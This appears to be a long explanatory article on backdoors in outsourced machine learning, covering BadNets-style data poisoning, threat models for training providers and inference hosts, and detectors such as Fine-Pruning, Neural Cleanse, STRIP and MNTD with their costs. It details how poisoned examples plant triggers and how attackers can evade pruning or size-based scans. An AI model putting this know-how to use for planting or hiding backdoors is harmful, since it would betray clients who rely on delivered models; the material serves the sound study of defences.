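# Backdoors in outsourced machine learning and the cost of defending against them

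## Outsourced training, hosted inference and neural backdoors

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the network works normally. Researchers also call backdoors Trojans, after an older kind of malicious software. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* that a computer with a Trojan likewise keeps running well, so its owner has no reason to look for one.

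Backdoors are a commercial problem because the people who rely on a neural network are often clients of a provider, a company that trains the network, runs it, or both for a fee. This business is usually called machine learning as a service (MLaaS).

### Weights, and why clients rent them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label; the label with the highest probability is the answer. The network calculates this output in layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write a single layer as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The layer multiplies the previous layer's output aᵢ₋₁ by a table of weights wᵢ, adds a list of biases bᵢ and applies a simple non-linear function φ. "The weights" usually means all of these constants, including the biases. Image networks of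 the kind Gu and colleagues studied have millions of them.

Training sets the network's weights. The trainer starts with random weights, runs labelled examples through the network and measures the error with a loss function, whose value grows as the network's answers move away from the correct labels. An algorithm then repeatedly shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. No practical method finds the best possible weights, so trainers settle for weights that work well. Even an honest trainer will get quite different weights from different random starting points, so a client has no single correct set of weights to compare with those of the delivered network.

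Training a neural network takes a great deal of computation. Gu and colleagues described jobs that ran for weeks on many processors, and noted that two days before a large conference's submission deadline in 2017, the price of a 16-GPU Amazon machine reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible. The barrier is higher for large language models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, observe that few organisations have the accelerators, data and engineers to train or even run one. Even clients with these resources cannot run models such as GPT and Gemini themselves, because the owners keep the weights secret. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, note that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on the client's data) and inference (running the finished model on new input) must therefore take place on the owner's machines. Clients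 have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service alone.

### A backdoored digit classifier

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. They stamped a small square in the bottom right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images, changed the labels of those 600 to 7, and trained the network on the full set in the normal way. It classified ordinary digits correctly 98.86 per cent of the time, about as well as a network trained on clean data. When an image carried the square, the network classified it as a 7 in 99.86 per cent of cases, whatever digit the image showed.

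The square is the trigger, the pattern or condition that activates the backdoor. An attacker wants high clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs the network handles correctly (here 98.86 per cent), and a high attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants (here 99.86 per cent).

A trigger can be an ordinary object. Gao and colleagues mention a pair of black-rimmed glasses that makes a face-recognition system mistake any wearer for someone with higher privileges. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) includes in its survey of the field networks that react to something already in the scene, such as a red car, so the attacker never has to alter an image. TrojAI, a research programme of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, spent several years testing ways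 to find backdoors.

Every detection method is complicated by the fact that networks without backdoors also have weak spots. Anyone can search a clean network for small changes to an input that make it give a wrong answer; researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Networks also learn shortcuts from their data, such as a link between cows and grass, and an outsider can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this sort were a major problem throughout the programme. Finding an input pattern with a suspicious effect is therefore not enough to show that somebody planted it.

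### Three threat positions

A client's ability to check a model depends on its access to that model. A defender with white-box access can read the network's architecture and all its weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses these terms in its taxonomy of attacks to describe the attacker's knowledge. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses them to describe the defender's knowledge, which is more useful when the client is the one who lacks information.

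Gu and colleagues describe a client that outsources training to a provider that may be dishonest. The client sends training data and a description of the network, including the number of layers, their sizes and the activation function φ. The provider returns the weights. The client then tests the network on labelled examples it has held back, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed threshold. The provider controls the whole training process, so it can add mislabelled examples, change the settings of the training algorithm or write the weights by hand. However, it can't attach a second network to detect the trigger, because the client fixed the architecture. It must fit the backdoor into the weights of the network the client ordered. It also can't see the held-back examples. The client can see its own data and every weight.

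The client sees much less when the model is proprietary. Jin, Zhang and colleagues consider a client who supplies data and training settings but never receives the weights and must keep using the provider's machines for inference, so it has only the data and the model's answers to examine. Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, add that a third party can introduce a backdoor without running the client's training job, either by supplying a poisoned dataset or by publishing a pretrained network that already contains one.

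**An intruder may alter a stored model** even when the parties that trained and store it are honest. The intruder gains write access and edits or replaces the file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes two ways to do this, hijacking a trusted maintainer's account at a public model repository and tampering with a download through a compromised mirror. The study is about malicious program code that travels with a model, but the same access would let an attacker swap the weights. Reese and colleagues cite the security firm Wiz, which found misconfigurations at the model platform Hugging Face that would have let an attacker start modifying other customers' models. Insiders have an easier time because they hold legitimate credentials. Reese and colleagues cite only one case of sabotage, in which an intern at ByteDance allegedly interfered with model training in 2024,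 and it is thinly documented.

The intruder controls the weights but usually has no access to the training data and no influence over the training. If the client hosts the model on its own servers, it has white-box access and may also have an earlier clean copy, which a victim of a dishonest trainer never has. A cryptographic fingerprint recorded at delivery would then expose any later change to the file. If the provider hosts the model, the client sees only its answers and depends on the provider to check the file against the fingerprint.

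**A dishonest inference host.** The host controls everything between the client's question and the answer. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a host can serve the model the client is paying for, a degraded version or a cheaper model, and can switch between them from one request to the next. The client sees the returned text and some standard metadata. That paper is about hosts that cut costs, but the same control lets a host install a backdoor without changing the weights. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) presents an attack in which a wrapper, a program around a classifier already in service, adds a hidden task without retraining the classifier or having any access to its internals. Inspecting every weight of that classifier would not reveal the attack. A host can also learn to recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

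*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) states the case for trusting the host, which much of the literature on private inference takes for granted: a cloud company depends on its customers' confidence, and a single detected act of tampering would destroy it. This is some reason to think a large company would not tamper as a matter of policy. The argument is weaker for an intruder or a rogue employee, who does not bear the loss, and it depends on tampering being detected. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not then being seen in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had turned up no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The scans are evidence against such an attack, but the same report describes the detectors' limits at length.

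### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

The natural way to check a delivered network, as in Gu and colleagues' setup, is to run it on examples it has not seen and count the errors. This check is almost useless for detecting a backdoor.

If the trigger appears by chance in a fraction p of ordinary inputs, a test set of n independent inputs contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly n × p when that product is small. A trigger that occurs in one input in a billion therefore has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a test set of 10,000. The client would need about 690 million labelled inputs for an even chance of seeing it at least once. One in a billion is a reasonable assumption, because a specific pattern of 30 bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1, occurs by chance about that rarely.

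Even if the test set contained the trigger, that would not be enough to expose the backdoor. The digit classifier above gets 1.14 per cent of clean images wrong, which is 114 errors in a test of 10,000. One triggered image would raise the total to 115, and no client would reject a network over one more error. A backdoor could escape notice even if the attacker carelessly chose a more common trigger. If one person in a thousand wears the style of glasses used as the trigger, a test set of 10,000 faces will almost certainly include it, about ten times over, but accuracy will fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. The client would have to go through the errors one by one and notice that some of the faces wear the same glasses.

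Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on typical applicants, but the provider privately sells applicants a service that tells them which trailing digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan. Testing a random sample of applicants reveals almost nothing about inputs that hardly ever occur unless somebody constructs them. A cleverer test might do better, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors escape every efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

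### What the defender pays

If the less demanding test fails, the client has to use one that takes more resources. The attack itself can require very few resources. In the digit example, it took 600 altered images and a training run that the client would have paid for anyway.

One way to look for a backdoor is trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger by searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, but computationally heavy. Checking the weights for statistical anomalies is much faster because the defender does not have to run the network, but it became much less effective on large architectures. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models because there are too many possible texts to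 search.

The client could instead repeat some or all of the training and compare the results, but this is difficult for one that outsourced the job because it lacked the resources for a single run.

Or the provider could prove that it did the computation as agreed. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to do this without revealing the weights, but Jin, Zhang and colleagues cite a system that can add as much as 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to produce one token (a word or part of one). Secure hardware, which runs a calculation in a sealed area of a processor, has less overhead but limited memory. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences for hosted language models and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without its cooperation.

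Clean data is a less obvious requirement for defense. Gao and colleagues assume the defender has a small set of trustworthy examples, which most clients can manage. Detectors that work from the weights need more, since they perform best with a reference set of similar networks that the defender already knows to be clean or backdoored. TrojAI's test teams trained 19,264 networks for their evaluations, roughly half with backdoors.

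Finally, defences can reduce accuracy. A client can skip detection, assume the network is compromised and alter it in the hope of breaking any backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, this always loses some accuracy on clean inputs, may leave part of the backdoor in place, and damages a clean network for no benefit. Detectors that screen inputs while the network is in use also reject some legitimate ones. Gao and colleagues set theirs to reject 1 per cent of legitimate inputs, and at that setting it missed fewer than 1 per cent of triggered inputs overall. At a million legitimate requests a day, it would wrongly reject 10,000.

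These costs suggest that the attacker has an advantage, needing only one working trigger while the defender must rule out all of them. Gao and colleagues note that a trigger can have any shape, size and position, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats as the realistic case a defender who does not know which trigger was used, if any. But the attacker's network has to pass the accuracy test, and the trigger has to work reliably. That reliability can reveal the trigger, because the network still answers 7 when a triggered digit is blended with pictures of other digits, whereas its answer for a clean image keeps changing. A defender who checks how the provider trained the network, or who disturbs every input before the network receives it, does not have to list the possible triggers. Does the attacker still have the advantage against such defences, and what do they cost the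 client?

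## BadNets: a training provider that tampers with the job

In 2017, several research groups showed that whoever trains a neural network can hide a backdoor in it. Later papers usually start from BadNets, by Gu and colleagues at New York University. The attacker in BadNets is a dishonest training provider, who has to return weights that fit the client's specification and pass the client's accuracy test.

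The provider can't attach a second network to look for the trigger, so the network the client ordered has to both classify images and recognise the trigger. Gu and colleagues found that it can. The provider doesn't have to work out the weights by hand, because ordinary training produces them.

### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

The provider picks some of the training images at random, copies them, adds the trigger to each copy and gives the copy whatever label it wants the network to output. It then mixes the copies into the training set, which researchers call poisoning, and trains in the usual way. Training now tries to make this total small:

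Σ L(F(x), y) + Σ L(F(x′), t)

F is the network and L is the loss function. The first sum is over the ordinary images x with their correct labels y, and the second is over the triggered copies x′ with the attacker's label t.

The training algorithm treats both sums alike. Suppose the training set contains a picture of a 3 with the label 3, and the same picture with one bright pixel in the corner and the label 7. To get both right, the network needs weights that let the pixel override the shape of the digit. The pixel is the only thing that all the triggered copies share, so what the network learns from them carries over to images it has never seen. The ordinary data doesn't counteract this, because the corner is dark in every ordinary image, as Gu and colleagues checked.

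### Why clean accuracy survives

A much simpler classifier shows why a backdoor need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. If the corner pixel is always 0 in ordinary images, the trainer can give that pixel any weight without changing the answers for those images. A large enough positive weight makes the classifier answer "yes" whenever the corner pixel is bright.

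Manoj and Blum turned this idea into a theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021). They consider classifiers with two possible labels and a learner that finds one with no errors on its training set. Their "memorization capacity" is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that permitted classifiers can label in any combination while still labeling ordinary data correctly. A backdoor attack of this kind is possible if and only if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one.

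The theorem also gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack. In the family of problems that Manoj and Blum work through first, which includes the simple classifier above, this number depends on the classifier's complexity and how reliable the trigger must be, but not on the number of clean examples. The poisoned share can therefore shrink towards zero as the client's dataset grows. For classifiers with far more inputs than the data needs, a randomly chosen trigger usually works, even if the attacker doesn't know what the data looks like. The proofs don't cover deep networks trained in practice, but these also seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

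### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with a standard digit classifier. Its two convolutional layers detect the same small patterns anywhere in the image, and the two fully connected layers that follow combine those patterns into an answer. Trained without tampering, the classifier was 99.5 per cent accurate.

The first attack used a single bright pixel as the trigger and aimed to make the network classify one particular digit as another. Gu and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network, and was sometimes slightly below it. At most 0.09 per cent of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

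The second attack was harder because the trigger had to turn every digit into the next one up, so the network still had to recognise the original digit. Its average error was 0.56 per cent on triggered images and 0.48 per cent on clean ones, compared with 0.50 per cent on clean images for the honestly trained network. Some of the digit attacks worked only after Gu and colleagues adjusted the training settings, which a provider is free to do. Poisoning more of the training images made the trigger more reliable but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. Poisoned images equal to 10 per cent of the training set were enough for the attack to work.

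### Traffic signs

The next experiment used a larger network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The dataset had 8,612 images. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They pasted a trigger onto signs in the training images, scaling it in proportion to each sign, and relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits.

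| Network (all figures in per cent) | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limits only | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues point out that the backdoored networks' average clean accuracy is comparable to the honest network's, so the backdoored networks would pass the client's test. That conclusion is fair for the yellow square and the flower. The bomb network is riskier for the attacker because it lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs. A client that checked accuracy on each type of sign might have become suspicious, but it would have needed some idea of what an honest network could achieve.

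Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. The test used one photograph of one sign, so it shows only that the trigger can work outside the dataset.

In another version of the attack, the trigger caused a random wrong answer instead of a chosen one. Accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3 per cent. The honestly trained network got 82.0 per cent of the same images right, so the yellow square itself had only a small effect. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the backdoored network's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

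### From US to Swedish signs

Many clients download a trained network instead of ordering a new one, and retrain part of it for their own task. This is called transfer learning. In the third experiment, the client downloads the backdoored network for US traffic signs and adapts it to recognize five categories of Swedish signs. The client keeps the convolutional layers and trains new fully connected layers on clean Swedish images.

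The backdoor survived adaptation to Swedish signs, but in a weaker form. On clean signs, the adapted network scored 74.9 per cent, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent of a network adapted from an untampered original. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the other network. The attacker can still make the network less reliable but no longer has close to full control over its answers.

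Retraining left the backdoor in place because the neurons that detect the sticker are in the layers the client kept. These neurons are inactive on clean Swedish signs, so retraining probably leaves the new connections leading out of them close to their random starting values. When the sticker appears, the neurons activate and add noise to the network's answer.

Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights that lead into these neurons, which takes no further training. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs dropped to 45.1 per cent, about 25 points below the honest network. The 25 per cent figure in the paper's abstract refers to this strengthened backdoor, not to the plain transfer. The drawback for the attacker was that clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3 per cent, more than 4 points below the honest network.

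### What the provider spends

The provider needs no data of its own, because the poisoned images are copies of the client's. If they make up 10 per cent of the training set, as in the digit experiment, each pass through the data takes about 11 per cent longer. But Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, repeated the traffic-sign attack with a triggered copy of each of the 6,889 training images, which doubles the computation in each pass.

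A provider could probably do it for much less by training the network honestly and adding the backdoor at the end. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning AlexNet, a well-known image network, took them under an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days. They were fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, but if planting one takes about as long, it adds less than 1 per cent to the training time the client is already paying for. The remaining expense is a person's time to choose a trigger and write the code that pastes it in, plus a few trial runs if the training settings need adjusting.

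### Unchecked files in a public collection

The transfer experiment matters only if an attacker can deliver a backdoored network to clients, so Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of pretrained networks, with 39 models. Each model had a page linking to its weights, which were usually on another server, and many pages also gave a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. A download script checked the file against the fingerprint, but users who downloaded the file by hand could skip the check.

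Twenty-two of the linked pages had no fingerprint to check. One popular model, Network in Network, had a fingerprint that didn't match its file. Gu and colleagues suspected that the owner had updated the file and forgotten the fingerprint, so this was probably not an attack. But 49 people had starred the page and 24 had left comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

Correct fingerprints would not have solved the problem either, because the list of models was a wiki. An attacker could add a backdoored model, or redirect an existing link, and supply a valid fingerprint for the malicious file. Conversion tools would then let the model spread to users of other software, including TensorFlow and Keras. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which tie a file to its publisher. A signature protects the client against an intruder who swaps the file, but not against a publisher who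 trained a backdoor into the model. These findings describe one collection in 2017, and model repositories may check their files differently today.

### Neural Trojans and three early remedies

Two months after BadNets, *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) described the same danger for a client who buys a finished network, perhaps already built into a chip. Its trigger is a different kind of input, rather than a mark on an ordinary one. The network is supposed to recognize handwritten digits, but the attacker trains it to give a chosen answer whenever the input is a 4 in a computer font.

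The researchers added 864 images of printed 4s to 60,000 handwritten digits and trained ten small networks, each with a different digit as the target answer for a printed 4. One of those targets was 4, the correct answer. On average the trigger worked 99.2 per cent of the time. Clean accuracy was 97.77 per cent, against 97.97 per cent for a network without a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues also tried three defenses in their small experiment and measured what these would cost the client.

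The client can **screen the inputs**. Liu and colleagues trained ten decision trees, which are simple rule-based classifiers, each to recognise one handwritten digit, and rejected any input that none of the trees recognised. This caught 99.8 per cent of the triggers but also rejected 12.2 per cent of legitimate inputs. It also required 60,000 labelled digits, as many legitimate examples as were used to train the network itself. A client with that much data would gain little by buying such a small network.

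The client can also retrain the network on clean data. With 12,000 labelled examples, a fifth of the original number, the trigger's success rate fell to 5.9 per cent. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by about 2 percentage points, whether or not the network had a backdoor. Retraining also requires the client to be able to change the weights, which a seller can prevent by fixing them in hardware.

The last remedy needs only black-box access and no labels. The client puts an **autoencoder**, a second network that compresses each image and then rebuilds it, in front of the original network. Because the autoencoder has learned only from handwritten digits, it distorts printed ones. It disabled 90.2 per cent of the triggers, but clean accuracy dropped from 97.77 to 95.41 per cent, which roughly doubled the number of errors.

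Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg objected that the remedies had been tested only on handwritten digit recognition, a task that most researchers consider unrepresentative of real computer vision. The choice of trigger also made defense easier, at least for the two remedies that act on the input, because a printed 4 differs from handwriting all over the image. A trigger of one bright pixel in the corner would leave the rest of a handwritten digit unchanged.

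### Pruning the neurons behind the backdoor

*Fine-Pruning* was the New York group's own attempt at a defence. If a backdoor relies on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, the client can run clean examples through the network and delete the least active neurons until accuracy begins to fall. This cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99 per cent to zero, and that of the traffic-sign backdoor from 98 to 35 per cent, with a loss of about 4 per cent in clean accuracy.

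The group then showed how an attacker could get around pruning. The attacker deletes the quiet neurons, trains the backdoor into those that remain, and then restores the deleted ones as decoys. This takes extra rounds of training, but the client's pruning now removes only decoys. The attack also shows that spare capacity doesn't have to mean spare neurons, because the same neurons can carry both tasks.

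Pruning followed by fine-tuning on clean data worked better against both versions. It cut the success rate of the face backdoor to zero and that of a speech-recognition backdoor to 2 per cent or less, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The traffic-sign backdoor still worked 29 per cent of the time in its original form and 37 per cent in the evasive one. A client with white-box access, some clean labelled data and the skill to train a network could run the defence in minutes on good hardware. It came with no guarantee, and Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg said that a cleverer attacker might find weights that survive it.

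### Less visible triggers

A person looking at the input can easily spot the stickers and printed digits used in these early papers. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran gave each image its own trigger, which usually has no effect on any other image. In *WaNet* (2021), they warped the whole image very slightly instead of adding a pattern. They explained the warping attack to 40 people and asked them to tell altered traffic signs from genuine ones. The participants got 28 per cent wrong, compared with at most 7.7 per cent for earlier kinds of trigger. Both attacks also got past Neural Cleanse, a detection method that searches for one small pattern able to change the network's output on every image.

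## Neural Cleanse: searching a classifier for an unknown trigger

Fine-Pruning changes a network without first checking whether it has a backdoor. Most clients would rather find out, and would like to see the trigger if there is one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats finding a backdoor as a search problem. The client needs the network's weights, a graphics processor and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but not the poisoned training data or any idea of what the trigger looks like.

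### The smallest patch for each class

To make a clean traffic-sign network classify every sign as a speed limit, a client would have to paste the same large patch onto each photograph, because the patch must outweigh whatever the sign shows. If the network has a backdoor that produces this result, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. The smallest patch that works for the attacker's class is therefore no larger than the trigger, which attackers tend to keep small to avoid notice.

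Wang and colleagues describe a patch with two tables of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for each pixel, and the mask m holds a value between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pattern covers that pixel. The patched image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. Earlier attacks used only 0 and 1, but intermediate values let a search algorithm change the mask in small steps.

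For a chosen class t, the client looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σ L(F(x′), t) + λ · |m|

As in the BadNets attack, F is the network and L is the loss function. The sum runs over the clean images. The first term falls as the network gives more of the patched images the label t. |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so the second term penalises large patches, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the network assigns more than 99 per cent of the images to class t when they carry the finished patch. The procedure resembles training, except that the algorithm changes the patch and keeps the weights fixed. It requires white-box access because the algorithm uses the weights to calculate which small changes to the patch would lower the total.

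The client repeats the search for every class and gets one patch for each. For the attacker's class, the patch usually resembles the trigger but doesn't match it exactly. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by a white square of 16 pixels in a digit network and a traffic-sign network, and recovered masks of size 12.0 and 14.7 in the same corner as the square. In a face network with larger images, the square had 576 pixels, but the recovered mask had a size of only 171. The penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, and the network may never have learned the square's exact shape and colour.

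### Deciding which patch is too small

The client must now decide whether the smallest patch is suspiciously small or just the smallest of a normal group. Suppose a network has seven classes and the searches produce masks of size 16, 52, 60, 64, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 64. The distances from the median are 48, 12, 4, 0, 2, 6 and 11, and the median of these distances, known as the median absolute deviation, is 6. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 1.4826 to get 8.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.

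The anomaly index of a class is the distance between its mask size and the median, divided by this number. For the smallest mask it is 48 / 8.9 = 5.4, and for the next smallest 12 / 8.9 = 1.3. The test flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so here it flags only the class with the smallest mask. The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the infected class distorts both. They would put the smallest mask only 2.1 standard deviations below the mean.

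The code published with *Neural Cleanse* includes a real example, a backdoored traffic-sign network. Its median mask size is 64.5, the deviation is 13.2 and the smallest mask is 16.1, which gives an index of 3.65.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four by poisoning the training data as in BadNets, and took two from another group, which had designed its triggers to excite particular neurons. The index was above 3 for all six networks and below 2 for the clean versions. But in a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the test flagged 23 clean classes as well as the infected one. A cut-off of 2 makes such false alarms likely when there are many classes. If the trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of clean classes would be flagged, or 29 out of 1,283.

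A client who has recovered the trigger can remove the backdoor much more easily. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training data (all of it for one small dataset), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the network on the whole sample for one pass. In the four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, the original trigger's success rate fell from at least 97 per cent to 6.7 per cent or less, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 3.6 percentage points. After the same training on clean images alone, the trigger still worked more than 93 per cent of the time.

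### One search per class

Each class needs its own search, so scan time grows in proportion to the number of classes. For the face network with 1,283 classes, a search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours on one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor. According to Wang and colleagues, a full scan takes up to 17 days for more complex networks, such as the two face networks from the other group, which had 2,622 classes. That works out to a little over nine minutes per class.

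Each search finds a roughly correct patch in its first few steps and spends the rest of the time refining it. The client can therefore save time by stopping every search early and finishing only those for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and for 100 random classes. The random classes are used to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. On the 1,283-class network, this cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and hardly changed the anomaly index.

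An attacker can lengthen the scan again with a partial backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. Gu and colleagues used partial backdoors in their single-digit attacks, which aimed to turn one particular digit into another. The standard search looks for a patch that works on images from every class, so the client has to search each pair of original and target classes separately. With 1,283 classes there are about 1.6 million pairs, and at 14.6 seconds each the scan would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues found a partial backdoor this way in a digit network, which has only 90 pairs. They suggested a divide-and-conquer search that would scale better, but left its evaluation to future work.

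Researchers still use Neural Cleanse to test new attacks. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) allows up to 300 search steps per class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes could require up to 300,000 steps.

### A search without the class loop

Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, found a way to avoid the loop over classes. A trigger that sends every image to one class also makes the network's outputs for all images nearly identical, whichever class that is. Their Scalable Trojan Scanner looks for a small patch that minimises

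Σ ‖F(x′ⱼ) − F(x′ₖ)‖ + λ · |m|

where the sum runs over pairs of patched images and measures how far apart the network's outputs are. The target class doesn't appear in the formula, so one search covers them all. The images don't need labels either.

The scanner then measures how varied the network's predictions are when every image carries the recovered patch. It uses the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of patched images that the network puts in class i. The entropy is 0 if all the images land in one class and about 5.4 if they spread evenly over 43 classes. If a trigger works at least 99 per cent of the time, the entropy can't exceed 0.135 with 43 classes, so the client can set a cut-off without any reference networks. In the experiments, backdoored traffic-sign networks had an entropy of at most 0.011 and clean ones at least 4.85.

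The scanner, which runs one search per network instead of one per class, took about 2 hours to scan ten backdoored networks with 43 classes each. Neural Cleanse took more than 9 hours. Since the scanner runs 43 times fewer searches but is only about 4.5 times faster, each of its searches must take as long as nine or ten per-class searches. The two methods would probably take about the same time on a classifier with ten classes.

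Harikumar and colleagues ran both sides of this comparison themselves and didn't name the hardware. According to the instructions for the *Neural Cleanse* code, a full scan of a traffic-sign network takes roughly 10 minutes, which is faster than either result. Because of how Neural Cleanse is designed, its running time grows with the number of classes, but the size of the gap clearly depends on the settings and the machine.

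The accuracy comparison leaves a similar doubt. In Harikumar and colleagues' test, Neural Cleanse flagged all 50 backdoored traffic-sign networks, but its F1 score of 0.68, which also counts false alarms, implies that it flagged about 47 of the 50 clean ones too. Wang and colleagues did not have this problem with their own clean networks. Harikumar and colleagues used a smaller network and triggers that worked anywhere in the image, which may explain part of the difference. The developers of Neural Cleanse also warn that they have seen wrong settings cause poor detection in several cases, and a client new to the method could easily make the same mistake.

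### Triggers that pass the size test

Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is small. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white-square trigger for the traffic-sign network and found the test stopped working beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was similar for digits and about twice as high for the face network with 1,283 classes. People can usually see a trigger that large, but it doesn't have to look like a sticker. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of a faint reflection across the whole picture, which changes many pixels a little. The search may reconstruct such a trigger, but the client will still accept the network because the mask isn't unusually small.

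The outlier test also depends on most classes being clean. In the traffic-sign network, once more than 8 of the 43 classes each had their own backdoor, the infected classes no longer stood out reliably from the rest. The searches still recovered the correct triggers, so a client could have recognised them by looking at the patches. Several triggers for the same class are easier to deal with. Wang and colleagues planted nine, and although each scan found only one, three rounds of scanning and retraining brought the success rate of all nine below 5 per cent.

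According to *Pick your Poison*, the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches Wang and colleagues designed it to find. It can also find a patch that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has tampered with. A dishonest trainer who expects the client to use Neural Cleanse can train the network to pass it.

### Shadow networks, repeated queries and a weight statistic

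Other detectors use the client's resources at a different point. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) relies on a classifier whose inputs are descriptions of other networks. The defender trains many "shadow" networks, some clean and some backdoored, and then trains the classifier to tell them apart. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt MNTD for a dataset of everyday images, with 200 clean and 200 backdoored networks and 50 classifiers that vote on each suspect network.

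This takes 400 training runs before the defender can check a single network, which is far too many for a client who receives only one. A model repository that receives 1,000 networks for the same task can spread the runs across all of them, at less than half a run per network. Harikumar and colleagues object that the variety of triggers in the shadow networks limits how well the classifier works, and that no defender can cover every kind of trigger and network.

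STRIP, the blending test of Gao and colleagues, checks each input while the network is in use. It runs N blended copies of the input through the network and rejects the input if the entropy of the answers is below a cut-off the defender set using clean examples. The test needs only black-box access, and the trigger's size has little effect on how well it works.

STRIP requires the client to run the network N + 1 times for each answer. With 100 copies of each input, a service that handles a million requests a day would have to run the network 101 million times. Running the copies in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computation, and a client who pays a provider per query would pay for each copy. Neural Cleanse takes hours at the start and adds no computation afterwards, whereas STRIP adds none until the network goes into service, after which the total grows with use.

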